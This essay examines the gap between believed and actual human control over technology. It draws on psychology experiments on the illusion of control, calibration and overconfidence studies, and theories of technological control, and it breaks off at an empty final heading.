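# Believed and Actual Human Control over Technology

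## What it means to control a technology, and how a gap could be measured

Control over technology is the ability of people, organisations and societies to decide what their machines and technical systems should do, and to make them do it. Engineers have studied it since the 1940s, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the science of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Philosophers and political scientists took it up in the 1970s, with pollution and nuclear power in mind, and much recent writing concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The British scholar David Collingridge summed up the subject by asking whether we can get our technology to do what we want and whether we can avoid its unwelcome consequences, a question that *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) repeats.

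People may believe they have more or less control over a technology than they do. A government that overestimates its ability to fix problems later will accept risks it would otherwise refuse, while one that underestimates that ability may abandon a measure that would have worked.

### The claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that people believe they control technology but mostly do not. They think they choose their tools for good reasons, see roughly where those tools will lead, and could change course if something went wrong. On this view, they actually trust their own judgement more than its record justifies, act out of habit, and decide large questions with too little evidence to settle them. Technologies spread through millions of such acts, producing a result that nobody chose.

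In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason to expect the problem to grow with human power. For most of history, the effects of an act were close to it in time and place, and people could judge them with ordinary good sense. The effects of modern technology spread, accumulate and may be irreversible. Each step also changes the situation in which people take the next one, so experience becomes a poor guide. Jonas argued that knowledge of consequences falls behind the technical knowledge that gives people the power to act.

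*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* summarises the political theorist Langdon Winner's bleaker view that people adopt a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it, and end up adapting themselves to it. The essay gives the example of software users who work around a bug for so long that they forget it is one. Such a user could feel entirely in control and get everything they ask for, because they have learned to ask only for what the program allows.

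The claim combines several distinct things. Overconfidence is a fault of judgement, habit is a way actions start, and poor information is a condition in which people decide. Each can occur without the others and without a false belief about control. An experienced driver changes gear by habit and drives better for it. A minister may approve a new chemical on weak evidence while knowing that the evidence is weak. Even many examples of habits and mistakes would therefore not prove the claim.

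### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on the loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to choose realistic goals that would not come about by themselves, and to reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. Nobody controls a journey faster than light, because the goal is unattainable. A lottery player does not control winning, because they cannot win reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The reliability required depends on the case. An engineer may promise that a machine will run 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller expects to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

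This definition ties control to the outcomes people want, while much other writing ties it to command over the machine. Either can exist without the other. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, Wiener's favourite warning, an enchanted broom keeps carrying out the apprentice's order long after he wants it to stop. He has lost control even though the broom followed his order, because he didn't want a flooded house.

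Some writers would reject any attempt to measure human control over technology. Edward Lee has argued that humans never had such control and so cannot lose it. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that an outsider can only disturb a complex social system, not command it, and they recommend "attunement" to its workings instead. Chin and colleagues answer that attunement, which means watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they call control. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find the word "control" as problematic as it is helpful. These objections are fair warnings against assuming that someone can direct a whole society. But control is a matter of degree. Some regulators can get a dangerous product off the shelves and others cannot, and there has to be a word for that difference. *Social Control of Technological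 Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that historical experience plainly refutes the extreme view that societies cannot control such risks at all.

Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires: setting goals and changing them when they fail; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to counter disturbances from the surroundings; and parts whose own goals do not defeat the purpose of the whole. A coarser division into three abilities makes it easier to compare believed control with actual control. *Foresight* is the ability to predict what a technology will do and how likely each outcome is. *Influence* is the ability to affect the outcome. *Correction* is the ability to notice a harm and reverse or limit it in time.

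A person in a car can have influence, foresight or the ability to correct mistakes, and lack the other two. Suppose the rear wheels start to slide on a wet bend and the driver instinctively brakes hard, which makes the skid worse. The driver has influence, because the pedal changes the car's motion at once, but does not foresee what the change will be. A driving instructor in the back seat knows exactly what the brakes will do but has no pedal to press. If the slide happens at walking pace in an empty car park, a driver who neither saw it coming nor can do anything while it lasts can make up for both by correcting afterwards, because the car comes to rest and the driver notices what happened and sets off again more slowly.

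Influence can also exist only in appearance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which asks what a person needs to supervise a machine effectively, uses the term "pseudo-options" for such cases, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which the system ignores the supervisor's actions by default. Pseudo-options are especially relevant to mistaken belief because they reduce a person's actual control without changing how much they appear to have. Correction can fail in a similar way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but be unable to use it in practice, because it has no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards.

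The three abilities also depend on one another. Correction, for example, can replace a good deal of foresight, but not all of it. Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to foresee the effects of a new technology. In his example, the motor car was easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee its effects on society; by the time people knew the effects, the car was too entrenched to change cheaply. He proposed relying on correction instead, by preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at small cost. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that this still requires some foresight. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, especially for monitoring, and a developer can't decide how much to spend without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee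 air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced the equipment to monitor it either.

### Believed control minus actual control

The *gap* is believed control minus actual control. It is positive when people think they have more control than they do, negative when they think they have less, and zero when they are right, including when they have no control and know it.

Psychologists have long distinguished actual from believed control. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, sorted more than 100 terms from the literature and distinguished objective control (a fact about the situation), subjective control (a belief) and the experience of exercising control. Averill (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls an earlier scheme that divides control differently, into behavioural control (acting on the surroundings), cognitive control (reducing uncertainty and giving events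 a meaning) and decisional control (having a choice). Averill devised this scheme for the study of stress, and it suits that purpose. It is risky for measuring the gap between believed and actual control, because a person may have a choice between buttons that do nothing, or find a comforting meaning in events they cannot alter.

Among the facts about a situation that Skinner counts on the objective side is *contingency*, which gives influence a number:

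ΔP = P(outcome, if one acts) − P(outcome, if one does not)

A hypothetical office worker has a thermostat. The room is comfortable on 80% of the days she adjusts it and 75% of the days she leaves it alone, so her actual influence is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. If she believes the room would be comfortable on only 30% of days without her adjustments, her believed influence is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and the gap between believed and actual influence is 0.45. A colleague who thinks the dial is disconnected puts her influence at zero, so his gap is −0.05, a smaller error than hers and in the opposite direction.

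The formula gives the same result as Chin and colleagues' account for the sunrise: ΔP is zero because the sunrise is equally probable with or without human effort. The two differ on reliability. A treatment that raises the chance of recovery from zero to 30 per cent has a ΔP of 0.30, a large influence by most standards, but still fails most of the time. A careful measurement would report both how much difference an action makes and how often the goal is reached.

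Foresight and correction need other measures. For foresight, researchers can collect the probabilities people state and see how often the events happen. For correction, they can compare how long people expect to take to find and undo a fault with how long they actually take, and include the cost of the damage in the meantime. A company that believes it can withdraw a faulty product in a week, but needs three months, has a gap in correction. These quantities have no common unit, so they cannot be meaningfully added into one figure. The gaps can also have opposite signs, as when an engineer is too sure of how a new system will behave but too pessimistic about the chances of repairing it.

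Measuring the gap requires measuring both believed and actual control, and arguments about technology often supply only one. Showing that actual control is low does not show that anyone believes it is high. Farmers, for example, have little control over the weather and know it. One also cannot assume that people normally believe they are in control. *Toward an Actionable Socioeconomic-Aware HCI* (2021), which defines perceived control as a person's belief that they can influence future events, stresses that it varies with social and economic position, and that people of low status often report having little control over their lives. Inferring beliefs from conduct is a poor substitute for asking. A government that licenses a risky technology may be confident of managing it, may think a rival will build it anyway, or may have run out of time. Even a direct answer is usable only if it concerns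 the same goal, over the same period, as the measurement of actual control.

### Individuals, organisations and societies

Control always belongs to somebody. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery driver who steals the truck and its load. The driver is setting goals and reaching them, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. They distinguish between control by individuals, by coordinated groups and by humanity as a whole. The gap between believed and actual control can be divided similarly, into individuals, organisations and societies, because both belief and control mean something different at each level.

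An individual has one mind, can be asked what they believe, and acts directly. An organisation acts through procedures, budgets and staff with purposes of their own, and its "belief" has to be interpreted because the chief executive's speeches, the safety plan and the engineers' private views may conflict. It can also do things no individual can, such as testing a product for years or recalling every unit sold. A society is even less unified than an organisation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a society's capacity to control a risk as a combination of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, and the last two have no real equivalent in an individual.

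For these reasons, a finding about one level does not carry over to another without further evidence. An organisation of overconfident people may judge better than any of its members if its rules force them to check one another. It may also judge worse if confident people win promotion and influence how others decide. Nor do individual skill and accurate self-assessment establish collective control. For collective effects, Jonas wrote, what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer". Every driver in a city may handle a car with skill and know the limits of that skill, while the city fills with exhaust that none of them intended.

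The *UCLA Law Review* article describes a subtler case, from work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how large a catch the stock can bear, political pressure favours the more hopeful estimates, and over-fishing follows. The society acts as an overconfident person would, though its biologists may be properly doubtful and its fishermen may be worried. The optimism could lie in how the institutions choose between estimates, so psychological tests of everyone involved might not detect it.

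### What each kind of evidence can show

No available kind of evidence precisely measures both believed and actual control for a whole society. Laboratory experiments are the most precise. For example, an experimenter sets how much a button affects a light, so actual control is known exactly, and then asks people how much control they think they have. Psychologists use this method to study the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence. But the stakes are small, the device is unfamiliar, and the results concern individuals rather than whole societies.

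Calibration tests compare people's stated confidence with the share of their answers that are right. They measure one component of foresight well, but a person who is too sure of quiz answers may be quite realistic about the machines they work with every day. Field studies of habit record how often a cue triggers an action without a fresh decision. They bear on the claim that people act without deliberating, but they measure neither believed nor actual control, since a habit may help or hinder a person's goals.

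Historical cases have the right scale and stakes, and they can show who warned of a harm, when, and how long the remedy took. But history runs only once, so researchers can only argue about what would have happened without a given decision. Authors also tend to pick technologies that went wrong, and hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Evidence of what people believed at the time has to come from letters, minutes and testimony, which may survive only in part. Studies of how governments use evidence add detail about what officials knew and whether they used it, but these studies alone can't show how much control the officials thought they had, or whether better evidence would have changed the result.

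Surveys measure beliefs directly, sometimes for a whole country, but do not show whether those beliefs are true. Scoring forecasts against actual events tests how well people predict important developments, including the progress of AI. But forecasters seldom make the decisions, and someone may predict a development accurately without having any power to change it.

Studies of people who use and supervise AI systems can measure both believed and actual control in realistic work. A researcher can ask a supervisor how many errors they expect to catch, plant errors in the system's output, and count how many the supervisor catches and corrects. The result is specific to that task, arrangement and system, and may not hold for the next model, whose errors could be rarer and harder to spot.

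## Laboratory experiments on how people judge their own control

Psychologists have run laboratory experiments since the 1960s on how people judge their own control, often in situations where people have none. For example, a person bets on a random draw and says how likely they are to win, or presses a button that does nothing and says how much influence they had.

### Langer's games of chance

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control and, in *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975), defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the real odds justify. What a person does affects the result in a task of skill but not in a game of chance. Langer predicted that people would confuse the two when a game of chance had features normally found in tasks of skill: competition, choice, familiarity and active involvement.

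In one experiment, people cut a pack of cards against an opponent and bet on who would draw the higher card. The opponent acted either confident or nervous. People bet more when the opponent acted nervous, although this had no effect on the cards.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best-known experiment, Langer's lottery among office workers. Each ticket cost a dollar and carried a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people picked their own ticket and 26 were handed one. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In another of Langer's lotteries, some people learned their three numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap everyone's ticket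 for one in a lottery with plainly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

But someone could ask $8.67 for a ticket while knowing that every ticket had the same chance of winning. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people may have picked a player they liked, or feared they would regret selling a ticket that went on to win. The price effect has also proved hard to reproduce, and Kühberger and colleagues failed in all four of their attempts in 1995. This led the statistician Andrew Gelman to conclude, in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), that the illusion is less robust than Langer's paper implied.

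### The button and the light

In a different kind of experiment, a person sits in front of a button and a light and decides on each of about 40 trials whether to press. Afterwards they rate how much control they had over the light. The experimenter has fixed the contingency, ΔP, in advance. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* (Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues, 2015) gives the following frequencies for two situations in which a person presses on half the trials and has no control.

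| | Light usually on | Light usually off |
|---|---|---|
| Press, light on | 15 | 5 |
| Press, light off | 5 | 15 |
| No press, light on | 15 | 5 |
| No press, light off | 5 | 15 |
| P(light, if pressed) | 15/20 = 0.75 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| P(light, if not pressed) | 15/20 = 0.75 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| ΔP | 0 | 0 |

Someone who calculated ΔP would rate their control as zero in both situations. People rate their control higher when the light comes on often, an error called the outcome-density effect, but their ratings are close to zero when the light is usually off. Alloy and Abramson published the classic demonstration in 1979, and according to *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, other researchers have since found the effect in a wide variety of tasks. In two light-bulb experiments described in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people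 also felt more control the more often the bulb lit up by itself.

People rely heavily on how often two events occur together when they judge whether one causes the other, which may explain this result. In the table, a press and a light occur together 15 times when the light is usually on, but only 5 times when it is usually off. When the light is usually on, it also comes on 15 times without a press. Those cases are equally strong evidence against the button having an effect, but they are less striking.

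Frequent pressing makes it harder for people to judge how much control a button gives them. In the version of the experiment described in *Obsessive–compulsive disorder patients have a reduced sense of control*, the experimenters told people to light a bulb as often as possible while also working out how far it depended on them. These aims conflict, because people who want the light have a reason to keep pressing, but they must leave the button alone on some trials to learn whether it works. Suppose a player presses on 36 of 40 trials and the light has a 75% chance of coming on regardless. The player will see about 27 lights after a press but will have only four trials to learn what happens without pressing.

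However, Msetfi and colleagues note that people generally recognise whether their actions make a difference, and that their ratings follow even quite subtle changes in ΔP. The outcome-density effect distorts a judgement that is otherwise fairly accurate. Clark and Wohl add that instructing people to think analytically reduces the effect.

Psychologists once explained the illusion of control as a way of protecting self-esteem, but people make the same mistake about things they only watch. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* cites experiments in which people came to believe that a fake medicine worked after being told only that patients took it and felt better. If most patients recover anyway, most of those who take the medicine will recover too. On this account, the illusion of control is one case of a broader tendency to see causes where there are only coincidences.

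Alloy and Abramson also reported that mildly depressed people did not show the illusion, and some psychologists concluded that overrating one's control was a sign of mental health. Later evidence is against this. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that Moore and Fresco pooled the available studies in 2012 and found that depressed and non-depressed people overrated their control by similar amounts, 0.53 and 0.60 standard deviations.

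### The size of the effect

Stefan and David (2013) statistically pooled the results of many kinds of experiments in a meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which is fairly large for psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a condition meant to produce the illusion scored higher than about 73% of people in the comparison condition.

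It is less clear what is being affected, because the experiments measured very different things. Stefan and David warn that the underlying phenomena may not all be of the same kind. A selling price, a bet and a rating of control over a light can all rise for different reasons, so an average across them does not measure the size of the gap between believed and actual control.

In a well-known 1975 experiment, Langer and Jane Roth had students guess the results of 30 coin tosses. They rigged the feedback so that everyone won 15 times, but some people had most of their wins early and others late. Those with early wins thought better of their ability to guess. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment online with 289 people and an animated coin. People with early wins remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses than those with late wins,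 and expected about 5.7 more in the next 100 tosses. The differences were in the same direction as in 1975 but smaller than Eben and colleagues had expected. The largest was 0.49 standard deviations, whereas four earlier experiments in Stefan and David's meta-analysis had averaged 0.89. Of the five questions, only the one about past guesses gave a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

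Eben and colleagues suggest that using a computer may have weakened the effect. In 1975 the experimenter tossed a real coin in front of the students, who called heads or tails while it was in the air and could have imagined they saw which way it was turning. Online, people are more likely to assume that a program picks the result at random.

None of the five questions was about control. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, had already raised this objection to the original study. A person may remember early wins better than late ones without believing that their own actions influenced the coin. Ejova and colleagues therefore measured memory and felt control separately, in a computer football game modelled on a slot machine. All 334 players scored on 8 of 48 kicks, whatever they chose. Players whose goals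 became more frequent towards the end felt most in control, the opposite of what Langer and Roth had found, but the groups did not differ in how many goals they remembered. A string of successes probably affects how capable people feel, but these studies conflict on whether the effect is stronger when the string comes early or late.

### Choice and prior belief

Choice has attracted the most attention of Langer's four features, and it matters most for the claim that people mistake having options for having influence. Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm the effect of choice when they tested it in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They published their analysis plans in advance.

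In the simplest version, people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received them at random, then played for 20 cents. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who had chosen rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45, a difference well within chance. It made no difference whether people chose before or after the computer had drawn the winning number. In another version, people had 50 cents to bet, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Experiments with a roulette wheel, a lottery with unknown odds and a tray of identical-looking chocolates gave similar results.

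To check whether their measures were sensitive enough to detect an effect, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which the numbers had different chances of winning, from 10% to 60%. People who could choose their number bet 25 cents, while those who could not choose bet 20 cents. When all the numbers had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents. Being able to choose therefore raised bets only when it gave people real control.

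Four later experiments seemed to show the illusion of control. One of several boxes held a dollar, and participants either chose a box or received one at random, then estimated the probability that it held the dollar. With three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among people who had chosen their box and 32.1% among those who had received one at random. Most participants in these experiments answered correctly, and the difference came from the minority who did not.

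Klusowski and colleagues explain choosers' greater confidence without assuming that choosing changes anyone's beliefs. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 already believe that the middle of three boxes is lucky and give it a 50% chance of winning and the other two 25% each, while the other 70 believe that all three are equal. If everyone can choose, the 30 believers take the middle box and say 50%, the other 70 say 33.3%, and the average is 38.3%. If the boxes are assigned at random, believers get the middle box only a third of the time, so their answers average 33.3%. The overall average is then also 33.3%, five points lower than when people choose.

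The last two experiments tested this by asking some people for their probabilities before they had a box. A quarter to a third already thought the boxes had unequal chances, despite having read that the chances were equal. If choosing created the illusion, people should rate their favourite box higher after choosing than before. In one experiment they gave it about 40% before and 38% after, and in the other about 38% and 37%.

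*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. The share who thought the boxes were unequal was 22.0% after choosing a box, 22.2% after getting one at random and 20.7% beforehand. Such beliefs were more common among people with gambling problems and people who agreed with superstitious statements about things like horoscopes and unlucky numbers.

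Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they ask whether the experiments test only a straw man. Real lottery players choose birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and choice is only one of the things that can make a game seem to involve more than chance. Klusowski and colleagues themselves say that competition, familiarity and active involvement remain possible causes. The remaining claim is narrower than the textbook one: about a fifth to a third of the people in these box experiments held a false belief about the odds, and the freedom to choose let them act on it. They were first mistaken in predicting which box would win, and became mistaken about their influence only when they thought that picking the right box would help.

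### When people underrate their control

In most of these experiments, participants have no actual control and rate their control on a scale that starts at zero. Every mistake is therefore an overestimate, which limits what the experiments can show about people in general. As Collins (2016) points out in another essay, *The illusion of the illusion of control*, nobody can believe that they have less than no control.

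In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) varied the amount of control instead. In the task that Collins describes, people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overrated their control when the click worked 0% or 15% of the time, underrated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that the bias seemed general because researchers had mainly studied situations where control was low.

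In 2023 other researchers alleged that several papers by Francesca Gino, a co-author of this paper, contained falsified data, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who collected the data for their joint work, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports a direct replication of the second of its three studies, which largely agrees with the original. The main finding therefore has some support independent of Gino's files, but the other two studies lack such support.

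One would also expect this finding from ordinary error. In a group where half the people perceive their control exactly and the other half mark a scale from 0 to 100 at random, the random marks average 50. The average judgement of the whole group is then (10 + 50)/2 = 30% when true control is 10%, and (90 + 50)/2 = 70% when true control is 90%. The group overrates low control and underrates high control by 20 points each, even though none of its members is optimistic or pessimistic.

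Careful people can produce the same numbers. A person who has seen only a few unclear results does well to lean partly on what they would expect in a situation of that kind:

judged control = *w* × observed control + (1 − *w*) × expected control

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the observations are less reliable. With *w* = 0.5 and an expectation of 50%, observations that average 10% lead to judgements that average 30%, and observations that average 90% to judgements that average 70%. Statisticians call such a pull towards the middle regression. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe a similar reversal in people's estimates of their own scores: too high on difficult tasks and too low on easy ones. (They treat overprecision, being surer than one's accuracy warrants, as a separate matter.)

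If regression were the whole explanation, the direction of the gap would depend mainly on how much control people have. The gap would be large and positive in a study of only roulette players, but might be negative in a study of only competent cyclists. Averaged over situations spread evenly from no control to complete control, the gap in the example above would be zero, but only because people there expect to have 50% control. If they expect 70% instead, then with the same weight they judge 10% as 40% and 90% as 80%, and overrate their control in every situation below 70%. The model doesn't determine the point at which people start to underrate their control, so that point has to be measured.

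Regression also fails to explain some results. It predicts that people with complete control should underrate it, since they can err only downwards, yet in the screen-colour task they were accurate, perhaps because a click that never fails leaves little uncertainty. The outcome-density effect is harder to explain. Both columns of the table above have a ΔP of zero, so a simple pull towards the middle should raise both ratings equally, but people give a higher rating when the light is usually on. Some of these tasks, including that of Msetfi and colleagues, also use a scale from −100 (the action completely prevents the outcome) to +100 (complete control). Zero is then the middle of the scale, so people can err in either direction and random marking would average zero.

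A more elaborate version of the regression account works better. A player who presses on 36 of 40 trials has good evidence about what happens after a press but poor evidence about what happens without one. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not the player presses, the player might correctly estimate its probability after a press as 0.75 but pull the estimate for no press towards the middle, to 0.625. The player would then believe that pressing raises the probability by 0.125, when it has no effect. By the same reasoning, however, ratings should fall below zero when the light is rare, and the studies that Msetfi and colleagues review found ratings near zero. People probably make noisy estimates and also treat frequent success as a sign of control.

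This kind of error is not always foolish. Gossner and Steiner (2018) show in a mathematical model that when people cannot avoid misperceiving a situation, the strategy that minimizes their losses may include an illusion of control. The consequences of each mistake matter. Pressing a dead "close door" button in a lift wastes a second, and so does failing to press one that works. Collins thinks underrating one's control could be the more serious mistake in daily life, where people influence much of what happens to them.

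### What carries over to technology

The findings apply most directly to machines that resemble the experiments. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a "stopper" button that brakes the reels. The result is already fixed when the reels start to spin, so the button cannot affect it, yet many gamblers feel that they caused a win by pressing at the right moment. On machines that take bets on several lines at once, playing more lines produces small wins more often without changing the overall rate of return. In the laboratory, people overestimate the effect of a useless button when small wins are frequent. These features are pseudo-options, like those in some arrangements for supervising machines, but here they are part of the product's appeal.

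The button experiments also suggest that people may have trouble judging whether their actions help when equipment nearly always works. An administrator might restart a server every Monday and find that it runs all week without trouble. If it would have run just as well without the restart, the administrator is like a participant who always presses the button when the light usually comes on anyway. To learn whether the restart helps, someone would have to skip it on some randomly chosen Mondays and compare the weeks. This is easy with a server, but skipping a safety procedure at a chemical plant may be unacceptable. People then have to judge the procedure without testing what happens in its absence.

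People with high control tended to underestimate it. A skilled operator of a dependable machine may likewise influence it more than they realise, and may give up on a fault they could have fixed. These experiments don't support a general rule that people who work with technology should trust themselves less.

Other features of the experiments make them a poor guide to how engineers judge their own control. Small stakes may exaggerate the illusion of control. Klusowski and colleagues cite work by Dunn and Wilson in which the illusion was weaker when people played for $5 than for 50 cents. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* reports that the illusion is not robust when people evaluate a series of gambles instead of a single one. Engineers have more at stake and many chances to see what their actions do. They also have test equipment and colleagues who may disagree with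 them. But a complicated technology gives slower and less clear feedback than a light bulb, which should make errors larger in both directions if the regression account is right.

The experiments mostly measure how much influence people think they have. A participant pressing a button doesn't have to foresee a harm that nobody has seen before, or withdraw a product that millions of people already use. Van der Leeuw and Dirks make a separate claim in *The illusion of control*, where they apply that phrase to whole societies.

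Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely set actual control or even measure it. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* gives this as the reason nearly all proof of illusory control comes from laboratories. For example, a regulator might introduce a safety measure that halves the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The probability of an accident-free year rises from 99% to 99.5%, so ΔP is 0.005. That increase may be worthwhile if the accident would be a disaster. But nearly every year will be accident-free with or without the measure, so the regulator could watch for decades without being able to tell whether it works.

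## Tests that compare confidence with accuracy

A regulator may never learn how much effect a safety measure has, but researchers can check the regulator's predictions. If someone with good *calibration* gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance, about ninety of them will happen. Calibration tests give the most direct evidence on whether people overestimate how well they can predict events.

### Three forms of overconfidence

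Moore and Healy showed in 2008 that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one actually did, as when a student believes she answered five of ten questions correctly but answered only three. *Overplacement* is thinking that one did better than others when one did not. *Overprecision* is being too sure of a belief, including a belief that one did badly. If a hundred students are each 90% sure that they scored below five, and only eighty did, they were too sure.

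Overestimation and overplacement tend to go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain this by the same pull towards prior expectations that may distort judgements of control. The pull is stronger when people judge others, because they know less about how others did. Suppose a student expects scores of about five on a ten-question quiz, but the quiz is easy and everyone gets nine. She might guess that she got eight and the others got seven, underestimating her own score but believing she beat people who did just as well. If the quiz is hard and everyone gets one, she might guess two for herself and three for the others, overestimating her own score but believing she did worse than they did.

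Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 trivia quizzes and earned money for good scores and for accurate predictions. Before the quizzes, the students expected an average of 5.36 points for themselves and the same for another randomly chosen participant. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, they estimated both scores again.

| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
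|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Overestimation of own score | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement relative to the other person | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

The same person can make both errors about the same thing. Moore and Healy cite evidence that smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. Experienced drivers tend to think they are better than average, while beginners think they are worse. A driver's belief that he is better than other drivers is therefore weak evidence of whether he overrates his ability to avoid a crash.

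### How researchers score confidence

In the usual test of overprecision, people answer questions such as "How long is the Nile?" with a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. About nine out of ten such ranges should contain it. A single person's score of seven out of ten is weak evidence of overprecision, because a perfectly calibrated person will get seven or fewer about 7% of the time. Five or fewer would be much stronger evidence, since a well-calibrated person would score that low only about once in 600 tests.

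Calibration alone doesn't measure knowledge. A person could get nine hits out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. For events that either happen or don't, forecasters therefore often use the Brier score, which rewards both knowledge and calibration:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 95% chance scores 0.95² = 0.9025 if it does not happen, while one who gives it 60% scores 0.36. If the event does happen, their scores are 0.0025 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

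Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time, a forecaster who says 60% will average (0.6 × 0.16) + (0.4 × 0.36) = 0.24. One who says 95% will average (0.6 × 0.0025) + (0.4 × 0.9025) = 0.3625, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

### Experts' confidence

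Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, the ranges contain it as little as 50% of the time. Expertise does not reliably help. IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, gave 90% ranges for facts about the IT industry and about the university, and the two groups were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the true values, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it. More information can also increase overconfidence. In a study by Oskamp, clinical psychologists and psychology students answered multiple-choice questions about a patient as they read more of the case history. Their confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy stayed below 30%.

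*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public collection of probability judgements by security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries made 63,130 judgements while attending defence colleges. Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements they thought 90% likely, 57% were true. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

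Statements that the officials considered more likely were true more often. But their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The results were similar when officials used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers. They were even more overconfident on the small share of questions about future events, though those questions may have been harder.

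These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Friedman notes that Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence work and found the analysts underconfident. He suggests that an organisation's procedures may restrain its members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. If so, the survey measures what officials would believe on their own, and the organisations they work for could be underconfident.

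Professional economic forecasters make considered predictions and get regular feedback. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to assign probabilities to ranges of possible growth and inflation. The Irish Times (2024) reports that, in an analysis of 16,559 of their forecasts since 1968, they were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. The same analysis found little optimistic bias, according to *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal* (2024).

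Liberty Street Economics (2024), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives a more favourable account of the same survey. It compares forecasters' stated uncertainty with the size of their errors, and finds that the two match for short-range forecasts but not for those more than a year ahead. The two accounts may disagree about the short range because they use different measures. The long range matters more for technology, because effects can take decades to appear, as the car's effects on cities and air did.

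Forecasts of experiments come closest to measuring whether people overrate influence, since a treatment's effect corresponds to ΔP. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects, and experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than others. Still, the average forecast predicted well which treatments would work best.

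### The illusion of explanatory depth

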